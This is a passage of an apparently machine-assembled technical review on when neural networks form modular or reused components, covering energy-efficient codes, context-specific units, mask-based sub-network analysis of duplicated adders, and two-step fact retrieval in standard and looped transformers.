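Whether theory predicts separate or mixed units depends on the constant b_in, which must be large enough to keep each unit's activity from going below zero. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, with all nine pairs equally common. A mixed unit that adds the variables needs a constant of 2 because of the pair (−1, −1), so its activity is *s*₁+*s*₂+2. Two separate units need a constant of only 1 each, so their activities are *s*₁+1 and *s*₂+1. The mean squared activity is 5⅓ for the mixed unit and 3⅓ in total for the separate pair.

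Now remove the corner (−1, −1), and choose the frequencies of the other pairs so that both variables still average zero and remain uncorrelated. (In sixteenths, these could be 4 for (0, 0), 3 each for (−1, 0) and (0, −1), 2 for (1, 1) and 1 for each of the other four.) The lowest sum is now −1, so the mixed unit needs a constant of only 1 and becomes the cheaper option:

| Pairs that occur | Mixed unit | Its average squared activity | Two separate units |
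|---|---|---|---|
| all nine, equally often | *s*₁+*s*₂+2 | 5⅓ | 3⅓ |
| all except (−1, −1), uncorrelated | *s*₁+*s*₂+1 | 2 | 3 |
| only the four corners, with *s*₁ = *s*₂ in 95% of cases | *s*₁−*s*₂+2 | 4.2 | 4 |

In the bottom row, the variables have a correlation of 0.9, but separate units are still more efficient because the mixed unit needs a large constant to handle the rare pair (−1, 1).

One mixed unit cannot convey both variables, so these sums compare only part of a complete code. Dorrell and colleagues prove the general result. For two variables with means of zero (flipping signs if necessary, so that neither minimum is further from zero than the maximum), the best code is modular if and only if

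(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The angle brackets mean an average, and each minimum is over the data. The inequality always holds when every extreme combination of the variables occurs. A missing corner does not necessarily break it, because a small gap may save too little energy. The size of the weight penalty makes no difference to the condition.

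The proof covers linear codes, but Dorrell and colleagues found the same tendencies in nonlinear networks. One network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions contained it and where in that region it was. Removing more of the combinations at the corners, where both outputs take extreme values, made the units more mixed. Correlating the two outputs by a similar amount while keeping the corners had a smaller effect, as did removing combinations along the diagonal. Without the energy penalties and the ban on negative activity, the units did not separate even when the two outputs were independent, so data that cover every corner are not enough to make an ordinary network modular.

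The condition also applies to networks whose activity changes over time. If a network must produce cos *t* and cos 2*t*, the outputs can never both equal −1, because cos 2*t* is 1 whenever cos *t* is −1. The best linear recurrent network (one that feeds its activity back into itself) mixes frequencies like these. When the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the outputs come arbitrarily close to every combination of values between −1 and 1, and the best network separates the frequencies.

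In another test, linear recurrent networks tracked their position in simulated rooms and their displacement from a reward. Some rooms had rewards in random places, and the rest always had the reward in one of two fixed spots. As the share of rooms with fixed spots rose, separate units continued to represent position and displacement. Units represented both only once every room had fixed spots.

This dependence on rare cases arises partly because the network must recover every variable exactly. When Dorrell and colleagues let the network give up some accuracy to save energy, it ignored very unlikely combinations.

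They also showed that separate modules can look mixed to an observer who doesn't know all the variables the network tracks. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each unit tracked one object. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two.

### When units divide by context

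Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, found units that specialise in one context. Each stimulus had three binary features relevant to the tasks and four irrelevant ones, and the input also indicated which of two contexts applied. Each task was a yes-or-no classification with a different random rule in each context. They trained ReLU networks with 200 hidden units on up to 20 such tasks at once.

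They also varied the input format. In the low-dimensional format, each feature had its own direction in the input activity. In the high-dimensional format, each combination of features and context had its own direction, as if one input stood only for small red circles.

Networks with low-dimensional inputs developed units that were active in one context and almost silent in the other, however many tasks the network learned. Networks with high-dimensional inputs showed no particular organisation by context when they learned only a few tasks. When they learned more, activity in the two contexts moved into different subspaces, although single units remained active in both.

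Johnston and Fusi attribute the context-specific units to learning speed. Inputs of intermediate format are the sum of a low-dimensional part and a high-dimensional part, so they trained separate networks on each part. In the network trained on the full input, context-specific units began to disappear at about the point where learning from the high-dimensional part alone became faster than learning from the low-dimensional part alone. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from the high-dimensional part, and the context-specific units then persisted over a wider range of inputs.

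The number of tasks matters because a network could divide its work in ways other than by context. It might use one set of units for large stimuli and another for small ones, if that made a particular task easy. Every new task rules out some of these alternatives, but a division by context always works. In a simplified calculation where each rule depends on one feature, the probability that a given alternative still works after a new task is 2/3 when three features matter, and it falls below 2% after ten tasks.

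The context-specific units may reflect the same tendency that *Make Haste Slowly* describes, even though that paper found no such units. In its theory, each context pathway is open in all contexts but one, so with only two contexts, as in Johnston and Fusi's main experiments, each pathway would be open in just one. The tasks also differ in other ways, however. An experiment with three or more contexts and low-dimensional inputs would help to distinguish a preference for context-specific units from a preference for units that are active in all contexts but one.

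Whether a modular or mixed organisation is more useful depends on what the network has to learn next. Johnston and Fusi found that networks with low-dimensional inputs, which had become modular, were faster to learn new tasks in familiar contexts and tasks in a new context that reused the rules of an old one. When the new context had unrelated rules, networks with unstructured activity tended to learn faster. *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) reports the same trade-off and extends the claim about low-dimensional inputs from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour more generally.

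Under lazy learning, a network can solve a task without forming modules. According to *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023), a network with strong initial output weights solves a context-dependent task by adjusting only those weights, so no modules form among its hidden units. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* describes a similar result in convolutional networks, where lazy learning left every hidden layer with a code that did not reflect the tasks. Modules built in by the designer may not matter much in this regime either. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* compared a recurrent network divided by task with an undivided one and found similar performance and internal activity.

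### Speed, generalisation and energy

These theories can make different predictions for the same task because they concern different objectives. *Make Haste Slowly* predicts what training leads to when it minimises only the error. Dorrell and colleagues describe the most energy-efficient code, which training may or may not find. Jarvis and colleagues also analyse training, but they judge the result by how much it depends on identity signals, a dependence that the training loss does not measure.

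The overlapping pathways in the three-context task, for instance, learn quickly but are wasteful. In contexts 2 and 3, three pathways are active, but their outputs sum to zero. *Make Haste Slowly* trained its networks without a penalty on activity, so this extra activity did not add to the loss. With a strong enough penalty, context-specific units might form instead.

Saving energy can also conflict with generalising on the same data. In the grid with the missing corner, the mixed unit *s*₁+*s*₂+1 saves energy. If the pair (−1, −1) appears after training, the unit's total is −1, which a ReLU turns into zero, the same output it gives for (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Separate units would represent the new pair correctly. In some cases where training leaves out a combination, the energy penalty therefore favours mixed units, even though the network would need separate ones to handle that combination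 later.

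## Small networks that learn the same operation twice

These theories do not predict how many adders an ordinary network will learn when nobody supplies gates or penalises activity. Csordás and colleagues tested this in 2020 by training standard networks on two sums, then finding the weights that each sum depended on. The result is early and the networks were small, but the experiment tests for reuse more directly than clustering a wiring diagram or recording unit activity.

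### Finding a sub-network with a mask

The method examines weights because looking at units alone can wrongly suggest that two computations share a part. Both may pass through the same unit but use different weights to reach it, in which case the unit does little more than pass signals along.

The researchers first train the network until it performs the whole task almost perfectly, then freeze its weights. Next they choose a sub-task, such as *a*+*b*, and learn a mask, which marks each weight as 1 (keep) or 0 (remove). Behind each mark is an adjustable number *l*, which sets the probability of keeping the weight:

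σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l))

This probability starts at about 0.9. At every step, the program draws a 0 or 1 for each weight, runs the network without the removed weights, and computes

loss = error on the sub-task + α × (sum of all *l*)

The second term pushes every *l* down, so a weight is kept only if the sub-task depends on it. A draw of 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so the program uses the draw to compute the output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. At the end, the weights whose keep probability is above ½ form the sub-network for *a*+*b*. The researchers then learn a second mask for *c*+*d* on the same frozen weights.

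Each mask must either keep or remove a weight, because a mask that could also rescale weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. If the penalty α is too small, both masks keep weights they do not need and sharing looks greater than it is, while too large a penalty removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, raising α until accuracy began to fall, and then reducing it slightly.

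Intersection over union compares two masks by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in either. Suppose one mask keeps 100 weights and the other keeps 400, including all of the first 100. The score is only 0.25, even though the second sub-task reuses every weight the first one needs. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the overlap by the size of the smaller mask, which gives 1 in this example. Their third test is an ablation that inverts a mask, removing the weights selected through training and keeping all the others.

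### Two sums, two sub-networks

In the double-addition task, the network adds two pairs of two-digit numbers and keeps the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own inputs and outputs. In a feedforward network, activity passes through each layer only once, so Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that can keep information from step to step and so could in principle use one adder twice.

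The masks for the two sums overlapped little. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, the feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time, and the LSTM 100% of the time. A network that used a single adder for both sums would have failed at both.

For comparison, they trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers. Removing the weights for one operation now did much more damage to the other:

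| Task | Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on that sub-task | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sums | feedforward | first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Two sums | LSTM | first sum | 2% | 100% |
| Add or multiply | feedforward | addition | 13% | 69% |
| Add or multiply | LSTM | addition | 2% | 6% |

So two identical operations were nearly independent, while two different ones shared weights that both needed. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs enter and the outputs leave than on how similar the operations are. The overlap scores alone would be weaker evidence, because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The intersection over union therefore could not have exceeded 0.26, even if multiplication had reused all of addition's weights.

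Csordás and colleagues checked whether their method could have missed a shared adder. After training, they copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so that nothing reaching the hidden layers distinguished one pair from the other. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers, which shows that the method can detect sharing and that this architecture can hold a shared adder.

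### What a mask can miss

A mask identifies one set of weights that is sufficient for a sub-task, but there may be others. Suppose a network has two adders, and each can add either pair of inputs. The mask for the first sum might keep one adder, and the mask for the second sum might keep the other. The masks would then not overlap, although both adders are reusable.

When Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks in the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole, accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights they had removed. The hidden layers must have contained more than one set of weights that could compute that sum. The result changed when they reduced the input and output layers to the weights that a mask for the full task had kept. Without the hidden weights for the first sum, the LSTM scored 16% on that sum and 97% on the other, so its two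 adders still looked separate. The feedforward network scored 7% and 62%, a much less clean separation. Csordás and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two settings. It seems safest to say that these networks had at least two adders.

The large feedforward network also failed another check. If a mask reveals an existing computation, then masking only some of the layers should do little harm, because the masked layers still produce the outputs that the unmasked layers were trained to use. This held for nearly every network Csordás and colleagues tried, but the large feedforward network on double addition lost accuracy when they masked only its early layers. They suspect that it combined several alternative pathways, some of which the mask cut in half. A smaller version behaved like the other networks.

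Networks with little spare capacity share more weights, so Csordás and colleagues chose large ones to ensure that a shortage of weights would not force the sub-tasks together. Layers of 400, 400 and 200 units are enough to learn the addition and multiplication task, but their feedforward network had 2,000 units in each layer. The lack of sharing they found therefore applies to networks with plenty of spare capacity.

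### Sharing when capacity runs out

Another experiment tested the effect of capacity directly. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to classify the same handwritten digits with the pixels in eleven different fixed orders, one after another, starting with the original order. A new first layer can undo each shuffle, so all the later layers could be reused. To make this as easy as possible, they gave every task a new first layer. In the later layers, they froze the weights that earlier tasks had used and trained the remaining weights together with a mask that could select both old and new ones.

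The overlap was below 20% while free weights remained, whereas complete reuse would have meant 100%. Tasks began to share a layer's weights only when that layer filled up, which happened first in the small output layer. The network was able to share earlier, since sharing in the later layers rose considerably when the masks started with a keep probability of 0.88 for old weights and 0.27 for new ones. However, a designer must know in advance that the tasks have something in common to set such a preference.

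Csordás and colleagues also looked for reuse in SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into moves. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks that have seen "jump" alone and "walk twice" often fail on "jump twice". They may have learned a reusable rule for "twice" but lack the evidence that it applies to "jump", or they may have no such rule and instead recognise particular combinations.

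To separate these explanations, the researchers first trained networks on all kinds of commands, including combinations with "jump". They then learned a mask on a restricted set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. If the network had a reusable rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it, because the restricted set used it with other verbs. But the remaining sub-network did poorly on combinations with "jump" in both an LSTM and a transformer. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the JUMP move. Masks learned on short commands also did poorly on long ones, and masks learned on easy mathematics problems did worse on hard problems of the same type.

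These results show that some weights serve only certain combinations. The network may still have some shared rules, because the penalty also removes weights that a general rule might need only in unusual contexts. The masked networks also did better on the missing combinations than networks trained only on the restricted set, so some of what they had learned from the full set carried over.

### Why routing is difficult

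Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle to reuse is routing. To use one adder for both sums, the network has to deliver *c* and *d* to it in the same form as *a* and *b*. In an ordinary layer, the weights that move a number also transform it, because each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. A layer passes numbers on unchanged only if its weights form a special pattern, such as a single 1 for each unit and 0 everywhere else. Training on the task does not particularly favour that pattern.

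The experiment with copied weights shows that the feedforward network needed little routing. Once the two pairs had identical input and output weights, one set of hidden weights could do the addition for both. When trained from random weights, the network instead learned a separate internal code for each pair.

A transformer's attention heads help it reuse an operation only in some cases. For *a*×*b* + *c*×*d*, a transformer can apply the same multiplier to both products within one layer. For *a*×*b*×*c*, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. Attention also delivers whole vectors, so it cannot pick out two numbers stored in different parts of one vector.

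These results may not contradict the race argument, because the experiments differed in several ways. In the routing task of Saxe and colleagues, the researchers' gates did much of the routing. Gates cannot be the only difference, because Csordás and colleagues in effect closed a gate when they set one pair's inputs to zero, and both pairs fed the same hidden layers. But *a*+*b* always went to the first output and *c*+*d* always to the second. In the terms of the routing task, each input domain trained with only one output domain, which left the pairs free to use different codes. The double-addition networks were also very wide, had ReLU units that could respond to one pair and not the other, and trained with Adam instead of ordinary gradient descent. Training a network to give either sum at either output would be a simple way to test which of these differences matters. If the race argument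 applies, the network should then share more of its hidden weights.

The contrast is sharper for handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, because Saxe and colleagues also used them and found that their networks did share parts across tasks. They trained all the tasks together, whereas Csordás and colleagues trained one task after another and froze the weights that each had used. Training no longer changes a frozen weight, so using it for more tasks cannot make it learn faster.

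### Subroutines that can be separated

Other experiments with masks give a more favourable picture of what gradient descent learns. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, asked whether networks split a task into subroutines. In one task, a network sees four images and must pick the odd one out. In three of them, one shape is both inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or learn a single template for the whole arrangement.

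Lepori and colleagues call the first solution structural compositionality. They trained a network on the combined rule, froze it, and learned a mask that kept as small a sub-network as possible while still computing "inside". If the network is structurally compositional, this sub-network should do well when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and poorly when it breaks the "touching" rule. The rest of the network should show the opposite pattern when the sub-network is removed.

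Lepori and colleagues tested two kinds of convolutional image network and a small version of the language model BERT, which judged grammatical agreement between words. Many of the networks showed the expected pattern, but the results varied by subroutine. In one set of image networks, "touching" depended on a small separable sub-network, while the number of shapes seemed to depend on weights spread more widely. As a control, they repeated the procedure on networks with random weights, because a mask can sometimes produce a useful function from weights that never learned it. Three of their results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from this control. Language models pretrained on general text produced separable sub-networks more reliably than those trained from scratch, but pretraining gave no clear benefit in vision.

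This is good evidence that ordinary training can separate subroutines, but not that networks reuse them. The double-addition network would pass a similar test, because removing the weights for *a*+*b* leaves *c*+*d* intact, even though it learned addition twice. Lepori and colleagues also trained a separate network for each combined rule, so no network had to detect "touching" as part of two different rules. To show reuse, one would train a single network on both "inside and touching" and "number and touching", learn a mask for "touching" from the first rule, and check that the same mask works for the second.

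Their results are therefore compatible with those of Csordás and colleagues, who also found partly separate weights for addition and multiplication. Lepori and colleagues point out that the SCAN experiments did not include a search for a sub-network that performs one operation, such as "twice". Without that search, it is hard to say how much of the operation different commands share.

### The fractured-representation hypothesis

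Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about duplicated functions. Their position paper, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, proposes that conventional training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. "Fractured" means that a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, like the two adders. "Entangled" means that functions that should be independent interfere with each other. Their ideal is a *unified factored representation*, in which each function exists once and stays separate from the others.

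Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small neural network draws each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to the networks and sometimes adds new units. Because the input is just a position, each hidden unit's activity at every position can also be drawn as a picture.

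Kumar and colleagues started with a network that had evolved on Picbreeder to draw a skull, then used gradient descent to train a randomly initialized network of the same architecture to draw the same skull. The two outputs look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so both halves of the skull depend largely on the same weights. Changing one weight can open the mouth while the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, the halves become symmetric only at the output layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture irregularly. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results.

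Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network looked disordered only because they had examined one unit at a time. They plotted the main directions of joint activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one kept producing coherent variations.

The cause of the difference is less clear, because Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways. Kumar and colleagues emphasise order, noting that symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, so later changes could build on it. They also cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a target may matter more than using gradients. Kumar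 and colleagues do not claim that gradient descent must always fracture a concept, and they leave open whether training on many skulls instead of one would unify the halves.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign of separate counting mechanisms, but a shared adder would also fail if the network passed it the wrong numbers. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but its correct answers could come from one shared mechanism or from several separate ones.

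Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can come closer to a unified solution under the right conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of evolved Picbreeder networks, randomised the weights on those connections and retrained the networks, and some symmetric features returned. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed one unit from each pair with very similar activity, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular, so part of the apparent disorder may have been duplication.

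Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero with the same number of weights, while removing similar units always scored above zero. Each image had a particular depth that gave the best results. Networks trained with Muon scored better than those trained with Adam, even though Muon prevented sharing in the routing task. These findings need not conflict, because the score measures whether the picture still shows the same object after small changes, so weights that barely affect the picture also raise the score.

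Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead of the wiring. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly developed more regular features. The penalty also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. With weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) alone, a typical run fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. Adding the penalty cut the median number of steps needed to solve new problems by a factor of about 12. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary. They did not count how many copies of an operation the transformer learned, and the number can't be inferred from faster generalisation.

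Whether a unified representation helps with later learning depends on what the network has to learn. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built small networks by hand to compute |*x*|, with one weight setting the slope on both sides of zero. They then trained these networks on positive inputs only, switching the target many times between a new slope and the old one. The hand-built networks kept the correct answers for negative inputs much better than networks that had learned |*x*| by gradient descent. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage when retrained on part of an image.

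The advantage holds only when the change is small and suits the shared structure. When the new slope was too far from the old one, gradient descent broke the link between the two sides. Lehman and Stanley expect the link to break also when the new examples are asymmetric.

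## Transformers that store the same knowledge at two depths

Language models store facts in their weights, and each layer has its own weights. Once the computation has reached a later layer, the model cannot look up a fact stored only in an early one, just as it cannot reuse an early layer's multiplier.

To answer "Who is the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?", the network has to retrieve the author, Mary Shelley, before it can look up her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft. If it must answer immediately, both lookups have to happen in one forward pass, so the fact about Shelley's mother must be stored in a later layer than the fact about the book. Other questions need the same fact in an earlier layer. To name the husband of Mary Shelley's mother, the network must retrieve Wollstonecraft early enough to look up her husband in the remaining layers.

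Suppose a network has an early and a late group of layers, each group can do one lookup, and every other fact is available in both. Whether it can answer then depends on where it holds the fact about Shelley's mother:

| Layers that hold the fact | Mother of Mary Shelley | Mother of the author of *Frankenstein* | Husband of Mary Shelley's mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| early only | yes | no | yes |
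| late only | yes | yes | no |
| early and late | yes | yes | yes |

The network needs two copies to answer all three questions. Training only on the fact does not push the network to form a second copy, because either copy alone can bring the loss to zero.

### Two-step questions in a small transformer

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether training forms such copies. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts linking it to other entities, which made 40,000 facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on every fact separately and on 273,600 two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. The network never saw the other 5% as part of a two-step question.

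After about 14,000 weight updates, the network was over 99% accurate on its training data but had never answered more than 9.2% of new combinations of the familiar facts correctly. After roughly 50 times as many updates, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. On two-step questions about the held-out 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million updates.

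To find out how the network produced its answers, Wang and colleagues identified the entity indicated by each layer's activity, and swapped activity between runs to see which swaps changed the answer. In the fully trained network, the first five layers retrieved the intermediate entity and the last three used it to retrieve the answer.

This arrangement eventually replaces memorisation because it requires less storage. A network that memorises every two-step answer stores 313,600 items (the 40,000 facts and the 273,600 answers). With the two-step circuit, it stores at most 78,000 (the 40,000 facts in its lower layers and up to 38,000 of them again in its upper layers). Weight decay favours the smaller total, and Wang and colleagues found that networks generalised sooner with stronger weight decay.

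The same account explains the failure. The 2,000 held-out facts never serve as the second step in training, so training does not push the network to copy them into its upper layers. When a question needed one of these facts as its second step, the lower layers still found the intermediate entity, but the upper layers had no fact to apply to it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this by holding out the facts for one step at a time. With long training, the network began to answer questions that needed a held-out fact in the first step, but it stayed near chance when the second step needed one.

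Wang and colleagues also trained a transformer to compare two entities, for instance by age, and here it did generalise to held-out facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network retrieved both ages in its lower layers, at different positions in the sequence, and compared them in its upper layers. One copy of each fact was enough, because standard transformers use the same weights at every position in a layer and so reuse knowledge across positions, though not across depths.

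### The form of the intermediate answer

A model may fail to combine two facts even when the second is stored in a later layer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included two-step questions about 450 of these pairs, but only the single facts for another 243. All four models performed at chance on two-step questions about the 243 pairs, such as where Russ's spouse was born, when they had to answer immediately. They knew the single facts, and they did well when they could write out the steps.

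If facts lay at random depths, about half of the pairs would already be in the right order, so accuracy would be around 50% if order were the only obstacle. Llama also still failed when Balesni and colleagues imposed the right order by training its early layers on the first facts and its middle layers on the second ones.

They suggest that the obstacle is the form of the intermediate answer. When the model learns who Russ's spouse is, it learns to produce an internal vector suited to writing the word "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, it may need a different vector, the one that represents Hay when the name appears in a question.

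Zhang and colleagues found such a mismatch in their small network. They compared its internal vector for an intermediate entity with the vector for the same entity as an input, and the similarity was about 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. On single-fact questions, the lower layers had already computed the answer, and the upper layers did little more than convert it for output. Training the upper layers to apply the held-out facts to internal vectors substantially improved two-step accuracy, although this extra training included no two-step questions.

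### Running the same layers again

Another remedy is to give different depths the same weights. *Universal Transformers* (2018) introduced a transformer that applies one block of layers repeatedly, feeding the output of each pass into the next. A learned rule decides how many passes each position gets. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) argues that a repeated block allows better reuse because similar operations can be useful at different depths. Researchers now usually call these networks looped or recurrent-depth transformers.

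When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers of their network share weights with the first four, it began to answer two-step questions about held-out facts, though much later than questions about familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues reached 97% accuracy with the same arrangement when only the second fact was held out and 84% when both were. The similarity between the intermediate and input vectors rose to 0.81, so sharing weights also brought the intermediate answer closer to the form that the first layers can use. The gains were smaller in some other settings. On ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata, accuracy was 74–79% when only the second fact was held out and 62–66% when both were.

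The benefit does not come from extra depth alone. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block on the 2,000-entity task and varied the number of passes through it. The block generalised to held-out facts with two passes but not with one. A standard eight-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes, also failed. With four passes, the block needed less than a third as much training as with two.

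Longer chains give better evidence of reuse. Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on a smaller set of facts, adding longer questions once a network had mastered shorter ones. One network needed over 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four steps, but very few more to reach 19 steps. Later, as few as 50 updates on 21-step chains raised accuracy on them above 90%. This would be surprising if the network had to relearn the facts for every additional step.

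Looped networks could also handle longer chains than they had trained on if they ran for more passes. After training on chains of up to 12 steps, a network trained with eight passes reached 19 steps, and one trained with six reached 14.

But *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that passes with the same weights can still do different things, because each starts from a different internal state. One of Kohli and colleagues' networks learned 16-step chains with only eight passes, so some passes must have covered more than one step. The block may therefore still store some facts twice, in both its earlier and later layers.

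Kohli and colleagues found that as the number of passes increases, a network's confidence in the correct answer rises to a peak and then declines, which they call overthinking. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) traces a similar decline to intermediate results that gradually lose the form the next pass needs, after which errors build up.

A network that repeats a block also has to learn when to stop. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer had to decide whether a path connected two points in a graph. Its learned stopping rule barely added passes for longer paths, and the model's accuracy fell to chance at eight steps. *The Neural Data Router* (2021) addresses this problem by giving transformers adaptive control over which operations happen when. A repeated block makes one copy of an operation available at every depth, but the network still has to learn when to use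 it.

### What repetition costs

Repeating a block saves weights but not computation. According to *Turbo Connection* (2026), a Universal Transformer's running time and memory grow in proportion to the number of passes. The same amount of computation could instead run new layers with their own weights.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this trade-off in 116 training runs. They estimated the size of the standard model that would predict text equally well after training on the same amount of text:

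equivalent size = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of weights that the looped model uses once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, and *r* is the number of passes. Each pass would be worth as much as a new block of layers if φ were 1, and extra passes would add nothing if it were 0. The best fit was 0.46, so four passes through a block are worth about 1.9 blocks (4^0.46) but take as much computation as four. In one example, a looped model with 410 million weights performed like a standard model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

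The penalty depends on the design, and improved connections between passes raised φ to 0.65. The penalty also concerns text prediction in general, which may not reflect the advantage of looping on multi-step questions. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematical word problems or simple reasoning tests, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved at the scale they could test.

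In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained much larger looped models, called Ouro, on up to 7.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). With four passes, models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. The looped models have far fewer weights, but four passes through 1.4 billion weights take roughly as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion. The standard models also came from other developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looping.

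In separate controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues report that looped and standard models both stored about two bits of knowledge per weight, but looped models were much better at combining facts. This is consistent with looping adding no storage but making each stored fact usable at more than one depth.

### Writing down the intermediate answer

A standard transformer can feed an intermediate result back to its first layer by writing it out, because each token it generates becomes part of the input to the next pass. Suppose the model is asked who the mother of *Frankenstein*'s author was. If it writes "Mary Shelley" before answering, her name enters at the first layer, and the model can retrieve her mother's name from whichever layer stores it. It then doesn't need a second copy of that fact in a later layer.

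Writing out the intermediate answer also puts it in a form the model can already use, because the answer leaves the network as a word and returns as ordinary input. Balesni and colleagues give this as the likely reason their fine-tuned models could combine facts in writing but not internally.

Writing out an intermediate result takes at least one extra pass per token, and the model must be able to express the result in words. Writing should also keep small internal errors from building up as they can in a looped network, because the same word always returns as the same input vector. However, a wrong word stays in the text and can cause errors in every later step.

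### How far this applies to large language models

The small transformers learned random facts about invented entities, each with its own token, and their training data presented each fact in only one or two forms. Large models have more layers, and their training data includes common facts in many contexts. If those contexts include two-step uses of the facts, training may well create the copies in later layers that Wang and colleagues' held-out facts lacked.

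Balesni and colleagues showed that a large model can sometimes combine a newly learned fact with one it already knew. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts about fictional people, such as that a woman's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions such as who created her favourite language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing out any steps. It could not have memorised the answers, because the people were invented for the experiment. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why this worked but combining two invented facts did not.

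Models also did better than chance on two invented facts that appeared together, either in one training document or in the prompt. This is weaker evidence of reuse across depths. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can read them there instead of retrieving them from its weights. When both are in the same training document, the model may learn a direct link from Russ to Showing and skip the intermediate step.

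With real facts, the larger models that Balesni and colleagues tested still did better when they wrote out the steps than when they answered immediately, although the gap may shrink as models grow. A correct immediate answer doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, because its training text may have stated the combined fact directly. The models they fine-tuned date from 2024, so current models may not fail in the same way. The synthetic experiments show how lacking a second copy of a fact can prevent a model from reusing it, but they don't measure how many facts a current model stores at more than one depth.

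## Changing goals, connection costs and sparsity

For most of the networks described so far, the loss measured only errors on a fixed set of tasks. Some researchers add another pressure, such as changing goals or a penalty for each connection, and check whether modules form. This work began with the question of why brains and gene networks evolved to be modular. The answer is unclear because modularity makes a system easier to modify, which helps an organism's descendants more than the organism itself.

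### Goals that change but share parts

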